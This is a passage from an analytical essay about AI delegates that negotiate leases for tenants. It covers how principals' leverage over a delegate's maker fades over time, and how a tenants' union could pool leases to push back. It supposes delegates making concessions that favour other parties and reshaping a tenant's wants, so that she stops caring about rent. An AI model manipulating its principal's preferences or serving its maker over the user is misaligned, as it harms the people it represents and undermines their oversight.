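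The maker must also need her business, and the concessions could gradually reduce that need. If the maker charges a fixed percentage of what its customers hold, its earnings relative to the whole economy fall to about 36% of their starting level after 50 rounds, and each dismissal costs it correspondingly less. By then the parties that received the concessions may be its more important customers. People therefore have the most leverage early on, when they have the least reason to suspect they will need it.

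Even with strong leverage over her delegate, a principal can only enforce the wants she has. If the delegate has taught her not to care about the rent, she will use her leverage to get quick settlements and will dismiss a loyal delegate that bargains hard. To protect her interests, she would need some contact with people and ideas that her delegate did not select for her.

One tenant's departure hardly matters to a large company, even when all these conditions hold. Krier's coalitions could help, but a delegate has little reason to organize a campaign against its own maker. A tenants' union could organize one instead by collecting its members' leases, comparing the rents that different companies' delegates obtained, and threatening to move ten thousand subscriptions at once.
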